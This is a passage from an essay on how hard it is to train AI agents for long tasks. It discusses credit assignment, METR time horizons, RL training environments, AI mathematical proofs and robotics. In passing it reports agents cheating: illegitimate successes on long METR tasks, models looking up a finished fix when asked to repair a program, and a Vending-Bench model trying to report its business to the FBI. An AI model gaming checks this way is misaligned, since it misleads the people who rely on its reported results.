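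- It has to settle on the goal. It stops weighing whether to prepare the room and starts working out how. The plan can be partial, so it needn't choose the sheets on Monday.
- It has to keep the goal when other errands interrupt.
- It has to fit later choices to the goal. If someone asks on Wednesday where to store some boxes, the spare room is no longer an option, and the sheets need washing by Thursday.
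- It has to revise the plan when the facts change. If the washing machine breaks, it finds another way to clean the sheets, and if the guest cancels, it stops.

Sticking to a goal conflicts with revising it. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this with simulated agents that earned points on a grid where targets appeared and vanished. "Bold" agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while "cautious" ones reconsidered after every step. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and the cautious ones did better when it changed fast. No fixed level of commitment works in every environment, so an agent has to judge when reconsidering is worth the time.

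A classifier doesn't need to form or pursue intentions. When a program labels photographs of chess pieces, its answer to one has no effect on the next, it has nothing to remember between them, and a trainer can immediately compare each label with the right one. If its accuracy is 95%, it stays at 95% over a million photographs. An agent's mistake, by contrast, changes the situation the agent faces next.

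### Where the extra difficulty comes from

The feedback comes late. By Friday evening the robot has done thousands of things, and the trainer learns only that the guest was or wasn't comfortable. Working out which of those actions mattered is the problem of credit assignment. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning hardly tries to solve it:

$$\Delta\theta \propto (R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

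Here $\theta$ is the system's weights, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability it gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, $R$ is the reward for the whole run of $T$ actions, and $b$ is the average reward. Karpathy described this kind of training to Patel as sucking supervision through a straw, because one reward is the only feedback on the whole run. The same factor, $R-b$, multiplies every term, so useful and useless actions in a run are reinforced alike. If the robot washed the sheets and also opened and shut the window forty times, an above-average reward from a happy guest reinforces both.

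Pointless actions average out over enough runs, but that takes a lot of experience. Suppose 100 actions contribute equally and independently to the final score, so that each accounts for 1% of its variation. If a trainer scores each action separately and needs $n$ trials to tell whether it helps, judging all 100 takes $100n$ steps. With only a single score at the end, it takes about $100n$ runs of 100 steps each, or $10{,}000n$ steps. Scoring only the end therefore multiplies the experience needed by roughly the number of actions in the task.

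Errors also compound. If each step goes right 95% of the time and the agent repairs no mistakes, the chance of completing 100 steps is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6%. To succeed half the time, the agent would need to get each step right 99.3% of the time, and for 1,000 steps it would need 99.93%. Repair makes an enormous difference. An agent that catches and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.5% per step, and it completes the 100 steps about 61% of the time. Training therefore has to teach recovery, which flawless demonstrations rarely contain. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the total cost of an imitator's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length, because its first error can lead it into situations that the expert never entered.

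Records of how people carry out long projects are also scarce, because people publish the finished report and seldom the months of false starts. Trials are slow, too. If a project takes a month of real time, a company can run 10,000 copies of its agent at once, but it must still wait a month before any of them can learn from the outcome.

### How little a pass or a fail can teach

Information theory puts a limit on what a single result can teach. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

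$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\ \text{bits}$$

A signal that records only whether the agent succeeded carries at most one bit per attempt, when the agent succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, it carries about 0.011 bits on average, because the trainer could have predicted the failure almost every time. By contrast, a model learning to predict text gets a signal at every word.

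In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared pretraining with reinforcement learning. He estimated that for most of pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits of new information. DeepSeek's R1 model, trained partly by reinforcement learning, wrote between 12,000 and 23,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, so a pass or fail provided less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take people about an hour and a half, Ord guessed that an agent writes a million tokens, which lowers the rate to less than one bit per million tokens. He estimated that reinforcement learning is between a thousand and a million times less information-efficient overall, and expected the gap to grow as agents took on longer tasks.

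Ord gave several reasons not to read too much into this. The figures are upper limits, and a model may also learn less than the limit from text. Scores for partial success can carry more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is much less useful to an agent than learning that it failed.

There is also evidence that reinforcement learning often draws out abilities a model already has. Picking one strategy out of a million takes only about 20 bits of information, since $2^{20}$ is about a million. If pretraining has already supplied the strategy, a few dozen informative results could be enough to select it, while building it from nothing would take far more. So Ord's figures, though a serious problem for an agent that starts with no knowledge, are a much smaller one for an agent that starts with a language model.

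He attributes the success of reinforcement learning to the great depth it produces in narrow areas. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at one game, but training on one game usually made them worse at another. He expects models to keep improving at whatever their developers train them for, and unexpected abilities to appear less often.

### Cotra's horizon length

Cotra's 2020 forecast made the length of tasks a term in an equation. In simplified form, the computation needed to train a model is

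$$C = F \times H \times D(P)$$

$F$ is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. $D(P)$ is the number of training examples, which grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters $P$. $H$ is the "effective horizon length", the average number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. For next-word prediction, $H$ is near the bottom of the range, since every word is scored immediately.

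Cotra didn't know what $H$ would be for transformative AI, so she spread her probability over nine orders of magnitude. The last column shows how the training compute changes with $H$, using round figures of $10^{16}$ for $F$ and $10^{14}$ for $D$.

| Horizon | $H$ in seconds | In everyday units | Her weight | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to $10^3$ | up to 17 minutes | 20% | $10^{30}$ to $10^{33}$ |
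| Medium | $10^3$ to $10^6$ | 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | $10^{33}$ to $10^{36}$ |
| Long | $10^6$ to $10^9$ | 12 days to 32 years | 15% | $10^{36}$ to $10^{39}$ |

(The other 35% went to her remaining anchors, such as the one based on evolution, and to the chance that none of them was right.)

The most exact form of the counter-argument is that if $H$ has to match the length of the work, an agent for week-long projects costs hundreds of thousands of times as much to train as a text predictor of the same size. But $H$ is an average, and useful feedback along the way shortens it. If one training example in a million is a 40-hour project and the rest last a second, the average is 1.14 seconds and the cost barely changes. If one in a thousand is that long, the average is 145 seconds. The dispute is therefore about how many long examples a model needs once it has learned from short ones. With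 ten trillion examples, even one in a million means somebody has to build ten million week-long projects.

### Measured time horizons

Since 2025 there has been a way to check how fast agents are getting better at long work. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, proposed the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve that is, in essence,

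$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. That length is the 50% time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because METR wants work that nobody could split up. An example is debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones could understand. Such work is close to what Bratman's account requires, although the agent is given its goal.

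The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more tasks, found the same rate over the whole period but faster doubling in recent years, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
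| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | by autumn 2026 | about a working week |

The last two figures are much less certain than the others. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In January she had forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40, but by March she thought this much too conservative. METR then warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November it published a new set with longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure for Astra comes from a press report on that update,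 *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The report gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Cheating also inflates the longest horizons. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours were illegitimate.

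*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that, for AI, tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take them 30, while beyond that difficulty rises steadily with length. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour ones. This helps explain the early progress after GPT-4, but not the later progress from one-hour tasks in February 2025 to tasks that take a working week in autumn 2026. That is more than five doublings in about 19 months, all in the range where difficulty rises steadily with length.

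### Why agents fail at real work

Horizons estimated from companies' own records are shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data on the tasks that OpenAI and Google employees give to agents. At 80% success, Naam put the horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, while estimates based on METR's tasks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Real tasks have unstated requirements and depend on knowledge of earlier work, while METR's are self-contained and scored automatically. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone.

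The figures fit poorly with the idea that this gap comes from agents losing track of longer work. If agents failed only through slips that occurred at a steady rate, 80% success at 16 minutes would mean about 8% success at three hours. Yet *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), citing the same study, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that they finished 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The two figures may cover somewhat different tasks, but the difference is large. The agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming jobs on the software that runs finished models, so the kind of work mattered a great deal.

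METR saw something similar with GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips would have produced mixed results on nearly all the tasks. The model seems to have lacked the skills and judgement that certain tasks required.

METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. Its staff found none of the AI designs good enough to use, although Faisal reports that they rated the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. The designs probably fell short because reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a research direction (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon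 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Late feedback is therefore an obstacle mainly when nobody can build a quick automatic check to replace it.

### What longer tasks have cost

From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the measured horizon grew almost 700-fold in about three and a half years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives growth rates that imply the computation available for the largest training runs grew about 90-fold in that time, or about 4,000-fold counting better algorithms. The horizon therefore grew faster than raw computation but more slowly than computation adjusted for better algorithms. This comparison alone neither confirms nor refutes the idea that the computation needed for training rises in proportion to the horizon, because the same computation also improved everything else the models do.

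GPT-4's training took an estimated $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so 90-fold growth puts the largest runs of 2026 at about $2 \times 10^{27}$, roughly ten times as many as the same growth rate gives when counted from GPT-3. If each training example had needed an hour of experience instead of about a second, those runs would have needed about $7 \times 10^{30}$ operations, far more than any company can afford. Yet AI companies' products complete tasks that take people many hours, so a model clearly doesn't have to do most of its learning on examples as long as the work it will do.

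Systems that form and pursue intentions may still become harder to train as developers use more reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published results to estimate that developers need about 10,000 times as much computing for reinforcement learning to match the gain from giving a finished model 100 times as much computing while it works on an answer. The first increases were practical because reinforcement learning started from a tiny share of the computing budget, but he expected further increases to become impractical soon. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data behind this estimate are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. As of November 2026, METR's measurements had not shown the slowdown that Ord's argument suggests.

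### Ways round the problem

An agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts learns almost nothing from its failures. Developers have mostly avoided this worst case by first training agents to imitate people. If imitation raises the success rate to one in two, each attempt provides about 88 times as much information. Karpathy's early web agent did not have this head start.

Trainers can also reward intermediate steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark each line of a model's mathematical solutions. A scoring program trained on those marks picked a correct solution for 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for one trained only on final answers. DeepSeek tried the method for R1 but gave it up, partly because its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was right. Another reason was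 that the learner can exploit flaws in a model that does the judging.

A learner can instead supply its own intermediate signal. The surprise formula $\delta_t$ rewards an action as soon as the agent's prospects improve. If the robot has learned that clean sheets on Thursday usually lead to a happy guest on Friday, it receives a positive signal on Thursday when it finishes the laundry. The signal is only as reliable as the robot's predictions.

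The approach closest to assembly is to train short skills and combine them. If the earlier 100-step job, with 95% success per step, is divided into ten stretches of ten steps, the agent completes each stretch about 60% of the time. If it can also recognise a failed stretch and start it again, with up to three attempts at each, it completes the whole job about 51% of the time instead of 0.6%, with no improvement in any single step. Retrying doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone, such as when a robot breaks a vase.

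### The argument that nobody can engineer an agent

Some critics think that no such method will be enough. Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, deny that engineers can build even an agent with an insect's intelligence. They define an agent as a machine that senses an open environment and acts on what it senses, so a self-driving car would count and an airport shuttle train would not. Their argument runs roughly like this:

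1. Open environments are full of complex systems, such as people, animals and weather.
2. These systems keep producing new elements and new kinds of interaction, behave differently in different contexts, and never settle into a stable statistical pattern.
3. To train an agent, engineers need samples, or sequences of rewards, that represent what it will meet.
4. Nobody can draw representative samples from a process without a stable pattern.

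A trained agent will therefore sooner or later meet something its training didn't prepare it for. For example, a self-driving car in San Francisco or the nearby mountains might encounter a flock of birds flying low over the road while a child runs after a ball, or a confused pedestrian stumbling out of thick fog.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that rare situations keep turning up. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. But by then Waymo had carried paying passengers around the city without a human driver for more than two years. They argue that because no sample is fully representative, no agent is possible, but this follows only if an agent must cope with every situation. Animals can't do that either. Landgrebe and Smith mention that a housefly can't adapt to a window pane, yet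 they still credit insects with intelligence.

Their argument about sampling applies to any learner with a finite past. They could answer that a fly is itself a complex system, while a computer runs fixed mathematics, but that would be a different argument. They also wrote that machine learning could not produce a machine that holds a real conversation, which language models now do routinely. Their claim that trained models don't generalise beyond a small scope is hard to reconcile with models that solve new olympiad problems.

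### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy thinks it will be possible to employ an AI agent as one would an intern, but in October 2025 he told Patel that this would take about a decade. He said that agents lacked intelligence, were poor at using computers, and couldn't remember what someone had told them. He also compared them to self-driving cars, where each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before.

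Part of this looked too slow within months. In January 2026 he wrote that within a few weeks he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself to having agents write about 80% of it. METR's horizon for software tasks then grew several-fold during the year. But his standard was a dependable colleague, and no system has met it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of ability, met the standard expected of an employee.

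By a rough calculation, raising reliability from 50% to 99% could add about two years. If failures came at a steady rate, an agent that succeeds at half of 40-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes. Extending that to 40 hours would take about six doublings, at one every four months. Failures are more uneven than this assumes, so the wait is probably longer, and the trend may not last. Still, a decade now looks pessimistic for work that a machine can check. It remains a reasonable guess for work that depends on judgement, where METR has only a few tasks and a short record.

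### Whether intention has to be trained

Landgrebe and Smith also object that nobody knows how to engineer the drive to survive that every animal has. Current AI agents don't appear to need such a drive. They take their goals from instructions, which fits Drexler's view that a system can carry out long projects without wanting anything of its own.

A language model can pursue a goal when a program runs it in a loop. At each step, the program sends the model the instruction and a record of everything done so far. The model writes the next action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the record. The goal persists because the instruction is in the text the model receives at every step. The model has also learned a good deal about pursuing goals from its training data, because the people who wrote it were pursuing goals. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models*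 (2022) that to predict what a writer will say next, a model has to infer something about what the writer believes and wants.

On this view, a system needs little more than a model of human text and a loop to have intentions. In spring 2023, in one of the first attempts at this, programmers ran GPT-4 in such a loop in a project called AutoGPT. The model wrote sensible plans but then often repeated itself or drifted off task. METR's figure of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 also comes from a model acting in a loop, so this setup could do some goal-directed work, but not much.

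In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a vending machine business for months of simulated time. Even good models sometimes failed after a small misunderstanding, such as assuming that an order had arrived when it hadn't. These failures didn't coincide with the model's memory filling up. One model decided that its business had closed, saw that the daily fee was still being charged, and tried to report this to the FBI. It had kept a goal of some sort, but it had failed to check a belief and revise its plan.

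The four demands therefore seem to differ in how much training they need. An instruction sets the goal, and a written record preserves it. Programmers could do both by hand in the 1980s, when Georgeff and colleagues built a system that stored explicit beliefs, goals and intentions and tested it on fault diagnosis for the Space Shuttle. Fitting later choices to the goal and knowing when to revise it require knowledge of the world and practice at recovering from mistakes. Agents have improved greatly at both since 2023, but developers also made the models larger, lengthened their working memory and added reinforcement learning during that time, so the trend alone does not show how much of the improvement came from training them to act.

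A robot that has to get the spare room ready for a guest by Friday can store that goal as a line in a file. But if the guest writes on Thursday that she is bringing her baby, the robot has to work out that this changes what "ready" means, find out whether anyone owns a cot, and still finish the laundry.

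## What AI systems in use show about breadth and gaps

If the robot fails to find a cot, its makers could build a simulated house in which a guest brings a baby at short notice, and train the robot there until it succeeds. AI companies now add many abilities to their models this way, and other companies sell them the simulations.

### Practice for sale

For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use RL environments. One environment is a working copy of Excel. It comes with tasks, such as making a table of revenue by region from raw data, and a program that compares the model's table with a correct one. Others imitate Airbnb or the Bloomberg terminals that financial traders use. The first environments covered mathematics and programming, but demand is growing strongly for ones that cover office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

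| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | $20,000 |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One task with its scoring program | $200 to $2,000 |
| Computing used to train a model on one task | $2,400 |

In January 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments, and investors have kept funding them. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*), and Plato raised $16 million in October to simulate whole jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). The buyers spend far more than this. Anthropic had discussed paying over $1 billion for environments in a single year, enough to buy a million tasks at $1,000 each.

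Makers of training tasks have to match them to the model's current level, because a model learns little from a task it almost always passes or almost always fails. Buyers therefore want tasks that the model can already do at least 2 or 3% of the time, and may drop a task once the model succeeds in about 70% of attempts. The makers also have to prevent cheating. Models asked to repair a program have looked up a later version that already contained the repair.

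The leading developers work on narrow problems one at a time, although they put all the solutions into the same network. They also try to choose problems where learning to solve one helps with others. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should share skills, and a founder said that mathematics tasks were easy to make but carried over less well to other abilities.

### Patel's dilemma

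Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that this spending is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI is close. People learn programs on the job instead of rehearsing every one they might need beforehand. If models will soon do the same, there is no point in teaching them Excel in advance, and if they won't, AGI is not near.

Patel's example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that classifying images was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do it. Patel thinks this misses why the biologist is valuable. She learned to recognise macrophages on slides prepared her laboratory's way without anyone having to build a training programme for it, and she can learn the next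 small task peculiar to that laboratory in the same way.

The example is persuasive, but the dilemma is not strict, because buying environments can make sense even for a company that expects a better learner soon. Suppose the company thinks there is an 80% chance that a new method will make $1 billion worth of environments useless after a year. If they earn $2 billion before then, it should still buy them. The spending is therefore weak evidence of what the company expects in the long run.

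Patel also considered the reply that training a skill once, for every copy of a model, is cheaper than having each copy learn it again for each customer. He agrees that this holds for using browsers and other common tools, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job consists of skills and knowledge specific to one company.

### Filling gaps until few are left

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of the recent progress credited to better algorithms came from better data. Companies pay doctors, bankers and scientists to write questions and show their reasoning. The expert systems of the 1980s also relied on specialists, who supplied rules instead of examples. This reliance may mean that the models still lack whatever lets a person learn without such help.

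The same facts can support the opposite conclusion. A company finds a valuable skill that its models lack, builds practice tasks for it, includes them in the next big training run, and looks for the next gap. That cycle might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if no model ever learned as efficiently as a person. It would speed up if AI built many of the practice tasks, or if each new skill needed less practice than the last. The company and its models would then work much like Drexler's development services, and might count as a general intelligence that learns by training its models.

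A rough calculation shows where the two sides part. The US government's database of occupations lists about 19,000 tasks. Giving each of them 100 practice problems at $1,000 apiece would cost

$$19{,}000 \times 100 \times 1{,}000 = 1.9\ \text{billion dollars}$$

which the largest AI companies can afford. But Patel's objection concerns tasks that differ from one employer to the next. The United States has about six million firms with employees. If each had only ten tasks of its own, the same treatment would cost

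$$6{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \times 100 \times 1{,}000 = 6\ \text{trillion dollars}$$

The figure of 100 problems is a guess, but changing it moves both totals equally. Filling gaps centrally takes little work for the skills that jobs share, but far too much for the skills they don't, unless models can learn those from very little practice.

### Whether better environments would bring a jump

Many early environments were bad. A researcher complained to Barber and Denain about buggy copies of websites that taught models nothing useful. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) argues that good environments are unlikely to cause a sudden leap, because environments had been improving all along and already accounted for part of the existing trend. A steady trend is the sum of many advances, each of which feels like a breakthrough to the people who made it, and progress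 would have slowed without them.

Redwood Research responds similarly to the idea that models will soon build good environments for themselves. It argues that models will help people build mediocre environments before they can build good ones alone, so the effect should be gradual.

The essay's simple extrapolation was that within three years, agents would complete half of the easily checked tasks that take people a month. This requires the time horizon to double about every six months. It has since doubled in under four months, though METR also changed its tasks during that time. Outsiders can't tell how much of the extra progress came from environments.

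### A way round through AI research

Some people who expect AGI soon think companies need all this practice only until their models can do AI research. The automated researchers would then discover a better way to learn. In 2025 Patel thought this very implausible, because machines that lack a child's ability to learn would have to solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. He also noted that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make consultants' slides.

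Patel (2026) has since changed his mind. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He had been watching their progress in fields where a machine can check the answers.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues for this route by distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can master either game. Likewise, the transformer works for text, images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, yet people use it for string theory. An algorithm that learned quickly from digital tasks might therefore learn physical jobs too, and its developers could test for this directly, which evolution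 never did.

The examples give that conclusion only partial support. Chess and Go both have exact rules and a clear winner. Transformers needed large amounts of new data for each new use, so the ability that transferred was learning from plentiful data, whereas the plan requires learning from little data. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years and make experiments much easier to run, but doubts that this will produce dramatically different kinds of models.

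Forethought also grants that abilities learned by reinforcement learning still seem to carry over to other tasks only to a fairly limited extent. If so, companies may need to build practice tasks for most parts of AI research before they can automate it. They would then have to start by filling gaps one at a time, which automating the research was meant to avoid.

### What customers pay

Patel also cited revenue as evidence. Office workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he argued that companies would spend trillions on models that could replace them. In December 2025 he said AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude below those wages. The gap was closer to three, since OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $30 billion a year.

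The gap between AI revenue and office wages has since shrunk. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). If office wages come to $30 trillion, the combined $131 billion is about 230 times smaller, a difference of a little over two orders of magnitude.

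Such rates scale up revenue from a short recent period to a full year, so they exceed actual revenue when a company is growing. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports revenue for a full quarter, equivalent to $68 billion a year. Growth is also uneven. Forlini reports that OpenAI's rate had barely changed in two months and was about 20% below the company's target.

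Patel expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions by 2030, but they may do so several years earlier. That weakens his case that models lack the abilities businesses want. But revenue doesn't show how a model gained an ability, because a customer pays the same whether the model learned bookkeeping from a thousand purpose-built exercises or worked it out unaided.

### From specialised provers to general models

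Mathematics allows a closer look at how a system gained its ability, because specialised and general systems have attempted the same kind of problem. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems each year, each worth seven points.

In 2024 Google DeepMind used two specialised programs on the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof had learned by reinforcement learning to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language. The programs solved four problems, taking up to three days on some, and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Both of the problems they missed were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, so combining the two programs still left a gap in what they could solve.

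A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used language models that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contest's time limit. Each solved five problems and reached the gold-medal score. The models were general, but Google had trained its model further on theorem proving and given it a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems. Aristotle, a specialised system from the startup Harmonic that writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five.

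In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems had earned perfect scores at a top maths contest, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. A perfect score doesn't show how much a company tuned its system for competitions.

These results count against the idea that AI needs a separate program for each branch of mathematics. They are weaker evidence against piecemeal training, because the general models had been trained on a great deal of mathematics before the contest.

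### Proofs of open problems

Olympiad problems have short solutions that the examiners already know, but in the autumn of 2026 AI systems also settled famous open questions.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture limits how much faster a quantum computer can answer certain questions than a classical one. A research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026). It combined software the company had built for research with an unreleased model from Anthropic, which makes general language models.

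OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the result, and the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said the proof introduces a completely new construction. This new construction is further evidence against Roitblat's view of insight problems.

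In November Anthropic, and then OpenAI, proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both companies specialise in general models, so general models probably wrote these proofs and OpenAI's October one. But a company can give a general model months of extra practice in mathematics, and the proof would look the same either way. Researchers also used AI in November to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem about prime numbers, and the same doubt applies to that proof.

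These proofs show that general models can reach extraordinary depth in mathematics. Automatic checks make mathematics easy for models to practise, but a bookkeeper's or a nurse's work offers few such checks.

### Whole projects

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Half the projects had taken a person more than about 11 hours. Judges compare the AI's files for each project with the freelancer's and decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good.

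A project tests integration better than an examination does. An agent making an animated advertisement has to follow the brief, use several programs, produce a video that plays, and notice if the product changes shape halfway through. Some of the first agents handed in damaged files or incomplete work, and the best succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

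A sixteenfold rise looks as if agents had suddenly learned to join their abilities. It could also come from steady improvement in the parts. Suppose each project has 20 requirements, and an agent meets each with the same independent probability $p$. Then it completes the project with probability $p^{20}$, and

$$0.832^{20} \approx 0.025 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.957^{20} \approx 0.413$$

Under these assumptions, cutting the failure rate on each requirement from 17% to 4% would be enough, without any change to integration. But real requirements depend on one another, so both explanations may be partly right.

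The index leaves out work that requires talking to a client or working on a team, and each project comes with a full brief. An agent can therefore score well without learning how a particular employer likes things done, and Patel thinks most jobs depend on that ability.

### Language models in robot bodies

If Moravec's paradox holds, the largest gaps should be in physical work. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. If the episodes were independent, chance could account for about ten points either way, so the exact score matters less than the model's ability to control the simulated body at all.

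Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 takes a more specialised approach, adapting a general model to robots. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on production lines with 96% success in a trial at Mercedes-Benz. The humanoid did one job in a real factory, whereas the language model did ten in a simulation, so the difference between 96% and 61% can't measure the value of specialising. A 96% success rate is also low for a factory. If it applies to each part, a robot that handles 500 parts in a shift will fail about 20 times.

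In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil said he expects machines to gain two abilities during 2027. The first is beating any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. The second is controlling robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Robots already fold clothes reliably in some homes, but he evidently thinks they are still too slow.

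### Two tests of research judgement

AI systems' abilities are also uneven within a single kind of mental work. Deciding which experiment to run or which proposal to support takes judgement that researchers usually acquire over years. Two tests from 2026 gave nearly opposite results on whether models have this judgement.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

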